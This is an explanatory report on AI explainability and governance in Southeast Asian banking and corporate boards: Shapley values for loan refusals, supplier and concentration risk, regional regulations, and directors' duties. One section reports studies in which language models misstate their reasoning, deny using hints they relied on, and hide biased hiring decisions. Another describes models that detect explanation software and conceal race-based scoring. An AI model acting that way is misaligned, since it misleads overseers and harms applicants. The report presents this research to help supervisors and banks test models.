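To tell Budi why his score is low, the bank has to work out how much each fact it used contributed to the score. The most common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among members who had contributed unequally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea for predictive models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and their software, SHAP, became a standard tool.

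Suppose a credit score runs from 0 to 100, higher is better, and the bank lends at 50 or above. The model uses two inputs, income and existing debt. The bank gets four scores for Budi:

- 50 if the model knows nothing about him, which is the average for all applicants (the base score)
- 60 if it knows only his income
- 35 if it knows only his debt
- 40 if it knows both, which is his actual score

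The model always needs two inputs, so to calculate the "knows only his income" result, the software keeps Budi's income, fills in the debts of many other applicants one after another, and averages the model's outputs.

Budi's score is 40, which is 10 points below the base of 50. His income raises the score by 10 points, from 50 to 60, if the bank adds it first, but by only 5, from 35 to 40, if the bank adds his debt first. The explanation Budi gets shouldn't depend on the order, so Shapley's method averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

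| Order | Income | Debt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 40 − 60 = −20 | −10 |
| Debt first | 40 − 35 = +5 | 35 − 50 = −15 | −10 |
| Average | +7.5 | −17.5 | −10 |

Income therefore contributes +7.5 and debt −17.5, which sum to the change of −10. For any number of inputs, the rule is:

contribution of an input = average, over all orders, of (score after adding it − score before adding it)

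The contributions always add up to the difference from the base score. An input that never changes the score gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties and also meets a condition about adding games together. That is a good reason to prefer the method to a rule of thumb.

Budi has no use for "−17.5". The bank could write to him:

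"We refused your application mainly because of your existing debt. Your income counted in your favour, but not enough to outweigh the debt. We used a monthly income of 9 million rupiah and debts of 60 million rupiah. If either figure is wrong, you can send us the correct one and we will look at your application again."

The last two sentences matter most, because they let Budi find a mistake. The bank should not add that he will get the loan if he pays off his debt. The score of 60 is for an applicant with Budi's income and an average mixture of debts, not for Budi without debt, and the Shapley values don't show what would happen if he paid off half. To find out, the bank has to run the model again with lower debts and see at what level the score reaches 50. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended this kind of answer, which they call a counterfactual explanation, in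 *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The EU court suggested something similar in the Austrian case.

If the model approves Budi's loan when his debt is set to 38 million rupiah, the bank can tell him so. It should add that this result holds only for the current model and only if nothing else about him changes.

### Where Shapley values mislead

Shapley values look precise, which can hide choices that the bank or its software made. One such choice is how to treat inputs that move together. Suppose bank deposits and declared takings are almost the same for most applicants, and a model uses deposits but ignores takings. One applicant's deposits raise her score by 12.

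One version of the method fills in missing inputs at random from other applicants. It correctly gives deposits +12 and takings 0. Another version fills them in with values consistent with the inputs already known. Since deposits can be worked out from takings, knowing either one or both raises the score by 12. The input added first gets all 12 points, so each gets +6 on average. The bank would then tell the applicant that her takings helped, although the model never used them.

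The random version has a fault too. If a model uses both inputs, the software makes it score people who can't exist, such as a stall owner with takings of RM6,000 and deposits of RM200. The model has learned nothing about such people, so its scores are close to guesses, and these go into the explanation. Hugh Chen and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on the purpose, and that for a loan applicant it is the one that describes the model. I think a bank can avoid most of the trouble by not giving a model two inputs that measure the same thing. Siddiqi's kind of scorecard usually drops one of them anyway.

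The contributions also depend on the comparison group. Budi's base score of 50 is the average for all applicants. If the bank compared him with other self-employed people instead, the four scores might be 42, 50, 36 and 40. His income would then contribute +6 and his debt −8. Debt would count for less than half as much, even though Budi, the model and his final score are the same. With a dozen inputs, changing the group can easily change which input ranks first, and so the reason stated in the letter.

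Two runs of the software may also rank inputs of similar importance differently. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for many models the software estimates the average from a sample. For models made of decision trees, which lenders often use, faster software can work out the exact values. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. The practitioners interviewed had no agreed way to choose between them. A bank should fix its method, comparison group and sample size in advance, since otherwise it could pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

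The most worrying limit for supervisors is that an explanation may not match how the model works. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that scored real people by race. Explanation software tests a model on artificial people, and these models detected them and scored them on a harmless input instead. As a result, the explanations often failed to list race as the main reason. Few banks would do this on purpose, but an examiner who relies only on a supplier's explanation charts could miss it. She can check by comparing actual decisions for similar people from different groups.

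### Why language models are harder to explain

Shapley values suit a model that takes a dozen inputs and outputs one number. They are harder to apply to a language model that reads a loan file and writes a recommendation. Its inputs are hundreds or thousands of words, and even 300 words can be present or absent in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Words also depend on each other, so removing "no" from "no missed payments" reverses the meaning. The bank could treat whole paragraphs as inputs and the probability of the word "refuse" as the output, but that would explain only one word, not the reasoning behind the recommendation.

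A language model asked for its reasons will answer fluently, but the answer may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

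Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

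Questioning a model directly may not reveal what its explanation left out. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models about the unusual content in the questions they were given. Their replies often denied relying on the hints, even when he had allowed them to use hints and the experiments showed that they had.

Hiring is much closer to lending than exam hints are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applicants whose names suggested different races and sexes. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this difference. If a bank used such a model for loans and kept its reasoning on file, the record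 would look fair even if the decisions were unfair.

Models have changed quickly since these tests, and a newer model's stated reasons may reflect its actual reasoning more faithfully. A bank can check this by changing one detail, such as the applicant's name or district, in 500 real files and running them through the model again. If the recommendations change but the stated reasons don't mention that detail, those reasons are not good enough to send to customers.

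A bank can also design the process so that it never needs the language model to explain its own reasoning. Software can use the language model to pull Budi's income from his bank statements, linking each figure to the line it came from. An ordinary scoring model then makes the recommendation, and Shapley values supply the reasons. A language model can still write the letter, as long as it is given those reasons and isn't asked to supply its own. This process is less flexible, since the scoring model can't weigh a remark in a letter from Budi's landlord. For lending to individuals, the tradeoff seems well worth making.

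### Accuracy against explanation

That design still leaves open which scoring model to use. Regulators could require one that staff can read in full, or they could allow a more accurate model that is hard to explain and ask for other safeguards.

*Managing explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, was published by the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors worldwide. The paper notes that few authorities have rules specifically about explaining AI, but that existing guidelines on model risk imply a need for it, because a bank can hardly document, validate and oversee a model it can't explain. Applied strictly, those guidelines could stop banks from using models that predict better. Since the available explanation methods have serious limits, the paper suggests that supervisors recognise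 the trade-off between explanation and performance, and accept less explanation where a model performs better and the bank manages the risks properly.

Where a bank uses such models to calculate the capital it must hold, the paper suggests limiting them to certain kinds of lending or applying an output floor. Under the international Basel rules, a floor stops a bank's own models from cutting its requirement below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives RM100 million and the bank's model gives RM60 million, the bank must hold RM72.5 million. The floor limits how much a badly wrong model can harm the bank's safety.

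Some evidence suggests that the gains from more complex models are large. Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó compared models on data from a major Spanish bank in *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (2021). They estimated that a model built from many decision trees could lower required capital by 12.4% to 17% compared with a simpler one. They also found that the most complex models did not always predict best.

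Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and debt, a carefully built interpretable model often does about as well as an opaque one. An explanation added afterwards is a second model that only approximates the first, and where the two differ, the explanation is wrong. Her argument is strong for ordinary lending but weaker for fraud detection, where the inputs are long sequences of payments, and it doesn't work for reading documents.

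Whether a regulator should give up accuracy for reasons that applicants can understand depends on how much accuracy is lost and how many refused applicants the reasons would help. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans, and all of them would repay. A readable formula approves 700 of them, and an opaque model approves 760 with no more defaults. The formula would do better overall only if clear reasons helped more than one in five of the 300 people it refused to get the decision reversed, which seems unlikely. If the opaque model approved only 710, clear reasons would need to help just over one in thirty.

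A bank can build both an explainable model and an opaque one and compare their performance on the same later loans before debating which to use. If the opaque model performs only slightly better, the bank has little justification for choosing it.

The comparison also leaves out what applicants can learn about a decision made by an opaque model. The bank can show Budi the income and debt figures it used, however complicated the formula, and that alone would expose a misread bank statement. A counterfactual can tell him what to change. But he loses the ability to argue that the formula is unreasonable, for example because it penalises uneven deposits. He would be unlikely to win that argument alone, so it falls to validators and supervisors, who can examine thousands of decisions together.

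The FSI's safeguards for capital don't help Budi. An output floor protects depositors when a model underestimates risk, but a bank that wrongly refuses him a loan is, if anything, safer on paper. A regulator that accepts opaque models for lending needs separate protections for applicants, such as a duty to disclose the data, a review by someone with time to read the file, and regular tests for unfair refusals.

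MAS appears to be moving towards allowing opaque models under stricter controls. Its draft would give these models a higher risk ranking but does not propose banning them. In July 2026, BNM was still considering the industry's replies to its discussion paper and had not chosen an approach.

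## AI that banks buy from outside suppliers

When a bank buys a model instead of building its own, the supplier has already decided whether the model is easy to interpret and may disclose little about it. Banks usually get their language models from suppliers, and many also buy credit scores, fraud detection or identity checks.

The bank can rarely see the data used to train a model it buys, so it can't check whether the data included people like Aisyah. It usually can't inspect the weights either, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. The supplier can also replace the model with a new version without any change to the bank's own software.

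A new version of a supplier's AI model can behave very differently from the old one. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Less of the code it wrote ran without editing, partly because the June version added formatting marks around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability. They were right, but a change in format can still stop a bank's software from reading the model's output.

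### What MAS expects

CNA reports that under MAS's final Guidelines, a bank remains responsible for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. This includes both a fraud model that the bank licenses and runs itself and one that a contractor runs for it.

MAS's December 2024 paper on good practice described banks that extended their in-house controls to bought AI, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*. The draft Guidelines made this an expectation. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* explains that a firm's controls for taking on, developing and deploying third-party AI should match the risk of how the firm uses it. The draft placed these among the life cycle controls, so they probably apply from October 2028.

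A bank's due diligence before it signs a contract has to cover the supplier's own suppliers too. A chatbot vendor may resell a language model from a larger firm, which runs it on a third firm's cloud. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) lists supply chain checks among the draft's expectations, along with tests on the bank's own data, audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI.

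Testing a supplier's model on the bank's own data matters because the model may have been trained on public test questions. With a bought credit score, the bank can score 2,000 past loans and compare the results with whether the borrowers repaid. This test can still mislead if the bank reported those defaults to a credit bureau and the supplier trained on the bureau's records, because the model was then trained on the test outcomes. The bank should therefore use loans that it made after the supplier finished training.

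MAS calls testing that makes up for missing information "compensatory testing". For example, if the supplier won't describe its training data, the bank can change only the occupation in a set of applications to learn how the model treats stall owners, though not why.

The most useful contract term for a language model is probably a fixed version that the supplier may not change without notice. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the notice period should be longer than the bank needs to test a new one. The bank should also settle in the contract whether the supplier may train on customers' conversations. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a payment firm with 30 staff usually has to accept the standard contract or find another supplier.

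The draft also called for contingency plans for high-risk AI. If a chatbot handles 5,000 conversations a day and each would take a staff member ten minutes, replacing it with staff would take about 830 hours of work a day, or nearly 120 people. A realistic fallback is a menu of fixed answers, with staff handling urgent cases. Switching permanently to another supplier takes longer, because instructions tuned for one language model often work worse on another and the bank has to repeat its tests.

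### How far down the supply chain

ASIFMA objected that the draft covered AI that a bank buys, AI that a supplier uses in its own work, and AI that a supplier later adds to an existing service. It said the scope could expand enormously because most suppliers will soon use some AI. It wanted MAS to cover only AI that financial institutions buy, and to exempt them from life cycle duties when the AI runs entirely in the supplier's environment.

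A rule limited to AI that the bank procured or configured would miss some harmful cases. For example, a debt collection agency hired by the bank might call borrowers with its own AI voice system, which could harm the bank's customers by threatening people who have already paid. The agency might also use AI to plan its staff rosters, which hardly concerns the bank. The AI's effect on customers is therefore a better test than who bought it.

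ASIFMA's argument about the controls was stronger, because a bank can't review the development process of a model it has never seen. ASIFMA proposed that suppliers remain accountable for what they control, supported by attestations and certificates. The division of responsibility between bank and supplier would depend on whose computers run the software. Certificates can save hundreds of banks from asking one supplier the same questions, but a certificate about a supplier's processes doesn't establish that a bank's chatbot quotes the right fee.

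It also asked when a supplier's disclosure is "inadequate" enough to trigger compensatory testing, and whether a copilot working in the background counts as "introducing" AI. Its members complained that suppliers often change products without telling them. They wanted notification duties to focus on general-purpose AI providers that have a direct contract with the firm. That would leave out a bank that buys a developer's model through a chatbot vendor.

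The wording CNA reports shows that MAS kept the broad principle of accountability. But the extra year for life cycle controls met ASIFMA's request for more time on complex areas such as third-party governance. MAS has also consulted on separate guidelines for third-party risk of all kinds, which may clarify how far that accountability extends. ASIFMA (2026) replied to that consultation in April.

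### Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

In Malaysia, the binding standards in *Risk Management in Technology* cover suppliers whether or not they sell AI. A bank must investigate a supplier before hiring it. The contract must give BNM access for examinations, require notice of substantial subcontracting, and provide for backup and for continuity if the arrangement ends. A bank must also consult BNM before it first puts a critical system on a public cloud. These standards deal well with a supplier's bankruptcy or data loss, but less well with a model that gets worse at answering questions.

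Indonesia also requires banks, under POJK 11/2022, to keep their systems in data centres and recovery centres inside the country unless OJK approves an exception, for purposes such as group-wide risk management. Banks must select and monitor technology suppliers carefully and secure audit access for themselves and OJK. An Indonesian bank whose chatbot sends each question to a model in another country may need OJK's approval, depending on what the foreign system stores and does.

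The location rule makes it easier for OJK to inspect a system and harder for a foreign government to cut it off. But it limits banks to models that a supplier hosts in Indonesia or that they can run themselves. If a bank runs a model from downloaded weights, the developer can't change it remotely. But the bank then has to secure and update the model itself, and the strongest models usually aren't available to download.

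The Bank of Thailand's (BOT) AI guidelines cover both third-party and in-house AI, so a Thai bank can't avoid them by buying a fraud model instead of building one. The BOT's binding rules on technology risk also apply to outside suppliers. Holding both kinds of AI to the same standard is sensible in principle, but a bank has less evidence about a model it bought, so it may need to test that model harder to reach the same confidence.

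### Relying on a parent's framework

For a local branch of a foreign bank, the AI supplier is often its head office. A bank in London or Tokyo may build one chatbot for 12 countries, validate it once and send it to every branch. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that firms may rely on a parent's AI framework and governance, which it said the consultation paper already allowed for. ASIFMA accepted that firms would have to apply the Guidelines proportionately and show that they had made suitable local adaptations.

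Local supervisors benefit when the parent bank tests models centrally. A Singapore branch with 60 staff can't test a language model as thoroughly as a central team of 40 validators. The parent's home supervisor may also have examined that team, and one global process is easier to follow than 12 local versions.

A global average can hide a local failure. Suppose a bank's head office tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions and finds 200 wrong answers, an error rate of 2%. If 300 of the questions were in Thai and the chatbot got 60 of those wrong, the error rate in Thai is 20%. The Bangkok branch should therefore run its own test, even if head office does everything else.

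Local control may be a bigger problem than testing. A local manager may have no power to switch off a system that 11 other countries use, and the staff who understand it may be off duty when it fails. MAS and BNM already treat services from a group company as outsourcing, so a branch can't assume that its parent needs no checking. Before accepting the parent's framework, a supervisor could ask the branch to run a drill in which it switches to its fallback without help from head office.

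### A chatbot that changes overnight

Suppose a banking group runs one customer chatbot in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Its software requests the supplier's "latest" model instead of a fixed version. One night in November 2028, the supplier replaces the model without notice, and the chatbot starts wrongly telling some customers that they can skip a loan instalment free of charge. To isolate what each framework adds, this example assumes that the deadlines in MAS's final timetable have passed and that the other countries' rules are as they were in December 2026.

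The chatbot's error rate rises from 0.5% to 4%, or from 25 wrong answers a day to 200. If staff read a sample of conversations once a week, 1,400 customers could get wrong answers before anyone notices. If the bank tested the chatbot with 300 standard questions every morning, it would see about 12 errors instead of the usual one or two, and would probably catch the change within a day.

| Regulator | Before the update | While the chatbot gives wrong answers | Afterwards |
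| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAS | Check the supplier, test the model, seek contract protections, plan a fallback if the use is high-risk | Monitor bought AI as well as in-house AI | Manage the new version as a change and review it |
| BNM | Investigate the supplier, secure access and exit terms | Oversee the supplier, treat customers fairly | Handle complaints and correct the harm |
| OJK | Select the supplier by risk, secure audit access, meet the location rule | Monitor the supplier, report a serious incident to OJK | Answer for customers' losses, including those a supplier caused |
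| BOT | Apply the AI guidelines as if the bank had built the chatbot | Monitor its performance | Fix and retest it |

OJK has the strongest rule on liability, because POJK 22/2023 makes a bank responsible for its supplier's mistakes as well as its own. A customer who skipped an instalment and paid a penalty can also show exactly how much they lost, which Aisyah cannot do after her loan was refused.

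MAS comes closest to addressing the update itself, but its Guidelines don't bind the supplier. If the supplier never promised notice of updates, MAS can only ask the bank why it accepted such a contract for a service its customers use and why its monitoring missed the change. A binding MAS notice also requires firms to report serious technology incidents within an hour of discovering them, but it isn't clear that wrong answers from software that is running normally would count.

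A court might take the customer's side anyway. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Southeast Asian courts don't have to follow that decision, but a bank that blamed its supplier would struggle to make a better argument than the airline's.

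### When many banks depend on the same models

A bank can't use careful contracts to remove the risk created when other banks buy the same AI model. Suppose each of ten banks uses its own model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least five fail together is about one in 40 million. If all ten banks use the same model, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so its materiality assessment would be the same.

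Singapore has already had a small case of this with a non-AI supplier. In October 2023, a cooling fault at an Equinix data centre disrupted DBS and Citibank on the same day, and about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed. Both banks had backup sites, but technical problems stopped them from recovering fully in time.

Lenders that share a model can also all make the same mistake. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only about one good applicant in 3,000 is refused by all five. If they all buy the same score and use the same cutoff, one in five is refused by all of them. Real lenders use different data and cutoffs, so the actual share falls somewhere between these figures.

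A second AI supplier protects a bank better against outages than against errors, because models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two suppliers may also rent the same cloud, so one outage could affect both.

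MAS's concerns when it published the draft included concentration and dependency on AI providers, according to Bird & Bird. If each firm's AI inventory lists the supplier and the underlying model, MAS can combine the inventories and count how many firms depend on each one, which no bank can do. Thailand would need three regulators to do the same. The count would be only as accurate as the entries, and a bank that lists just its chatbot vendor may not know whose model the chatbot uses.

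The suppliers also work across borders. In 2026, the Executives' Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks (EMEAP), a forum of 11 central banks and monetary authorities, took up AI and financial stability. Its members include MAS, BNM, the BOT, the BSP and Bank Indonesia, as well as the central banks of China, Japan and Australia. A regional forum suits this problem because one model developer may serve banks in every member's market. EMEAP can compare members' information and agree on common questions for suppliers, but it can't make rules. Bank Indonesia represents Indonesia, although OJK would hold much of the information about banks' suppliers there.

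The European Union's financial supervisors can oversee critical technology suppliers directly, and named the first 19 in November 2025. Southeast Asia's financial regulators don't appear to have an equivalent regime, so they mostly reach a model developer through the banks that buy from it. A single mid-sized bank has little leverage over a global AI company, and even a whole country's banks may be a small part of its sales.

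Frontier models, the most capable AI models, can endanger even banks that buy no AI. Attackers can use them to search for flaws in software that many banks share, which leaves less time to fix a flaw before someone exploits it. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce to strengthen the sector's resilience to such risks, Tan reports. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) adds that MAS planned to issue supervisory expectations on quantum resilience later that year.

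Cooperation makes sense because one bank's discovery can protect the others. If a bank finds that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a common payment library, a warning within the hour would help the others more than a report next month. Banks may hesitate to share these warnings because they can reveal a bank's own weaknesses to competitors and to MAS. The association represents banks, so small payment firms that use the same library would need another way to receive the warning.

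## When company directors rely on AI

A shipping line or a supermarket chain can use AI to pick investments, decide which customers get 90 days to pay, value a company it wants to buy or draft an announcement to shareholders. Financial supervisors don't normally examine these uses, and the AI guidance for banks doesn't apply to them. The main rules come from company law, which covers careless decisions by directors whatever tools they used.

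A director may upload the board papers to a chatbot and ask for a summary. Directors may also rely on AI without knowing it, if a manager used it to write the papers.

### Duties of care in four countries

In Singapore, section 157(1) of the Companies Act 1967 requires directors to act honestly and use reasonable diligence. Inexperience doesn't lower the standard, and special expertise raises it. Singapore Courts' *Sentinels, not Sleuths* summarises a 2025 appeal involving Goh Jin Hian, a director of a fuel trading company that had drawn about US$146 million from its banks for sham cargo trades. The judges found that he had breached his duty of care because he didn't know that the company traded cargo. But he didn't have to compensate the company, because it hadn't proved what a careful director would have done and how that would have prevented the loss.

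Kennedys' *Directors’ duties in the digital age* applies the ruling to AI. Directors don't need technical expertise, but they should know how the business uses AI and what can go wrong. By that reasoning, a director who doesn't know that the finance team writes its acquisition papers with a chatbot falls short, though less seriously than Goh did.

The maximum fine for breaching these duties rose from S$5,000 to S$20,000 in May 2026, and serious offences can also bring up to 12 months in prison, according to *Commencement of Key Changes under the Corporate and Accounting Laws (Amendment) Act* (2026) from ACRA, Singapore's company registrar. A claim for the company's losses can cost a director far more than the fine.

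Malaysian directors must use their powers for a proper purpose and in good faith, and exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, as Donovan & Ho's *Breach of Directors' Duties* explains. These duties come from section 213 of the Companies Act 2016, and the maximum penalty for breaching them is five years in prison and a fine of RM3 million.

Indonesian directors face a heavier burden of proof in court. Under Article 97 of the 2007 company law, directors are personally liable for losses caused by their fault or negligence. To avoid liability, they must prove that they weren't at fault, managed the company prudently and in good faith, had no conflict of interest, and acted to prevent the loss. Philippine law is more lenient. Section 30 of the Revised Corporation Code of 2019 makes directors liable for gross negligence, bad faith, conflicts of interest and knowingly approving plainly unlawful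 acts, but not for ordinary mistakes.

| Country | Duty of care | Relying on other people | Protection for business decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Companies Act 1967, s 157 | s 157C | Court practice |
| Malaysia | Companies Act 2016, s 213 | s 215 | s 214 |
| Indonesia | Law 40 of 2007, Art 97 | No list of advisers in Art 97 | Art 97(5), if the directors prove its conditions |
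| Philippines | Revised Corporation Code, s 30 | No list of advisers in s 30 | Court decisions |

Boards can also delegate their powers. Section 216 of Malaysia's Act lets them delegate to a committee, employee, expert or other person, but they remain responsible for what that person does unless they had good grounds to think the person reliable and competent. Singapore companies' constitutions usually allow delegation, and the directors still have a duty to supervise.

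### The business judgment rule

Careful boards sometimes buy companies that turn out badly. The business judgment rule protects directors in such cases if they made an informed decision in good faith. Malaysia added the rule to its company law in 2007, along with provisions on delegation and reliance, as Balan, Saw and Tan, in *Directors’ Duties of Care, Skill and Diligence*, explain. The current version is section 214, which HHQ's *Business Judgment or Boardroom Complacency* describes as a protection against honest errors. The 2007 text, which the companies registrar SSM publishes, set four conditions, and section 214 keeps them:

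- The director acts in good faith for a proper purpose.
- The director has no material personal interest in the matter.
- The director is informed to the extent he or she reasonably believes appropriate.
- The director reasonably believes that the decision is in the company's best interest.

Malaysia's Federal Court read the 2007 version of the business judgment rule as creating a presumption that a director who meets its conditions acted with due care, according to Conventus Law (2020). In *IRIS Corporation Bhd v Tan Sri Razali bin Ismail* (2025), a passport technology company sued nine former directors over a £2.05 million investment in a British firm. Malaysia's Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it found that the directors had acted honestly and with reasonable care. The rule does not protect directors in cases of fraud, self-dealing or undisclosed conflicts of interest (The D&O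 Diary, *Business Judgment Rule in Malaysian Corporate Law*, 2026).

Singapore has only an informal version of the business judgment rule, according to *The Business of Judging Directors' Business Judgments in Singapore Courts*. In *ECRC Land Pte Ltd v Ho Wing on Christopher and Others*, reported on vLex, the judge observed that courts should not use hindsight to replace decisions that directors honestly and reasonably believed were best for the company. Philippine courts have taken a similar approach since the 1960s. In Indonesia, a lower court sentenced Karen Agustiawan, a former head of the state oil company Pertamina, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a stake in an Australian oil field. The Supreme Court freed her in 2020, treating the purchase as a business judgment and not a crime.

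Directors who copy an AI system's answer may not have made a judgment. In a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said it was "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use Australia's business judgment rule. Under that rule, the director's belief that the decision is good for the company need only be rational, meaning it has some arguable reasoning behind it. Malaysia's version requires a reasonable belief, which is a harder test for a director who can't explain where the AI's answer came from.

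Some scholars worry that directors will use AI too little. Bell cites Patrick O'Malley, who argues that boards may increasingly have to use AI to count as properly informed. Bell thinks a duty to consult everything AI can find goes too far, since the board only has to ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide. O'Malley's argument, which doesn't require directors to let software make the decision, gets stronger as the tools improve. If software could have checked all 2,000 of an acquisition target's contracts overnight, a board that had staff read 50 of them may have to explain why.

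### Whether AI can be an adviser

Section 157C of Singapore's Companies Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Use of information and advice*, allows directors to rely on three groups of people: employees whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent, professional advisers and experts acting within their competence, and other directors or committees acting within their authority. Directors must act in good faith, make proper inquiry where circumstances call for it, and not know that the reliance is unwarranted.

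A chatbot isn't a person in any of these groups. Singapore law counts companies as persons, but not software. According to Foundingbird's *Section 215. Reliance on information provided by others*, Malaysia's section 215 covers officers, other directors, committees and, on matters of skill, "any other person retained by the company". A board would have a weak argument that by paying for a chatbot it has retained the developer, since developers' terms usually warn customers to check the output, and it's hard to reasonably believe in the expertise of an adviser who disclaims it.

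Directors can use a chatbot without breaching their duty, even though section 157C doesn't cover it. The section doesn't cover spreadsheets either, because they aren't persons, and directors use them every day. A court would instead apply the ordinary test of reasonable diligence. Directors can usually trace a spreadsheet's result through its formulas, but a figure from a language model may have no source.

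The harder case is a finance chief who uses AI to write a paper and gives it to the board. Section 157C probably still applies, because it covers information "prepared or supplied" by an employee, and she supplied the paper even if software wrote it. Bell, discussing similar Australian wording, suggested that directors may also need to believe that she uses AI responsibly. He proposed that boards require managers to declare when they used AI, how they checked the results, and whether they consider them reliable. His lecture is not binding on courts, but Malaysia's provisions are similar enough to Australia's that Malaysian judges could find his reasoning useful.

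Singapore and Malaysia allow only natural persons to be directors, so AI can't have a seat on the board, but directors could still give it a good deal of power. Bell describes a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, which in 2014 gave an algorithm called VITAL observer status without a vote. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make investments that VITAL didn't support. A Singapore board that bound itself this way would give up discretion that its directors are supposed to exercise.

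A takeover bid can also require a human adviser. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026) explains that if managers try to buy out a Singapore company covered by the takeover rules, the board should appoint an independent adviser. A chatbot on the target company's own account would not count as one.

### Securities regulators, exchanges and directors' institutes

Malaysia's securities regulator has addressed AI directly, but mainly for the firms it licenses. An appendix to Securities Commission Malaysia's *Guidelines on Technology Risk Management* (2023) sets out guiding principles on AI and machine learning, including transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and practical accuracy and reliability (Tan, *Securities Commission issues Guidelines on Technology Risk Management*).

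The revised guidelines took effect on 19 August 2024, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC’s Guidelines on Technology Risk Management Take Effect Today* (2024). According to Skrine's *Securities Commission Malaysia’s revised Guidelines on Technology Risk Management comes into effect*, the Commission can appoint an independent reviewer to check a firm's compliance, but the part on AI is only guidance on ethical use. The guidelines cover entities that the Commission licenses, registers, approves, recognises or authorises, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2023). A brokerage therefore has to consider them when it uses AI to choose shares, but a listed plantation company doesn't have to when it uses the same software to choose an acquisition.

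For other listed companies, general rules cover AI without naming it. The Singapore Exchange requires boards to comment each year on whether their internal controls, including those over information technology, are adequate. A company that uses AI to write its announcements can't blame the software for a false one, because Singapore's securities law covers misleading statements that a person ought to have known were false. Thailand's securities law, which its Securities and Exchange Commission enforces, has a business judgment rule for listed companies. To rely on it, a director must show that they honestly and reasonably believed the decision was in the company's best interest, had sufficient information and had no personal interest in it.

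OJK's rules come closest to specifying who may write a valuation. If a listed Indonesian company makes a deal worth 20% or more of its equity, it must generally hire a registered appraiser. The appraiser could use AI, but the board couldn't use AI in place of the appraiser. None of these general provisions covers whether managers must label an AI-written board paper, how long a company should keep the prompts, or whether it should tell shareholders that software produced a valuation.

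Directors' institutes offer more practical advice, though it isn't binding. The Singapore Institute of Directors' *Much Ado About AI* advises boards to adopt an AI governance framework, put a named manager in charge and consider a technology committee. Singapore Management University's *AI Governance* describes a course for directors that the university developed with the institute. The Australian Institute of Company Directors has gone further by publishing *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), a full guide with company case studies.

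AI still seems to be a secondary subject for many boards. The Sun's *How boards should tackle AI risks and rewards* cites research by Malaysia's directors' institute, which found that only 15% of boards prioritised technology risks and 26% had taken tangible steps to strengthen digital oversight. In her August 2026 *Singapore Institute of Directors (SID) Directors Conference 2026 Opening Keynote Address*, the Singapore minister Indranee Rajah mentioned AI only briefly and spent much longer on climate reporting.

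### An acquisition with an invented figure

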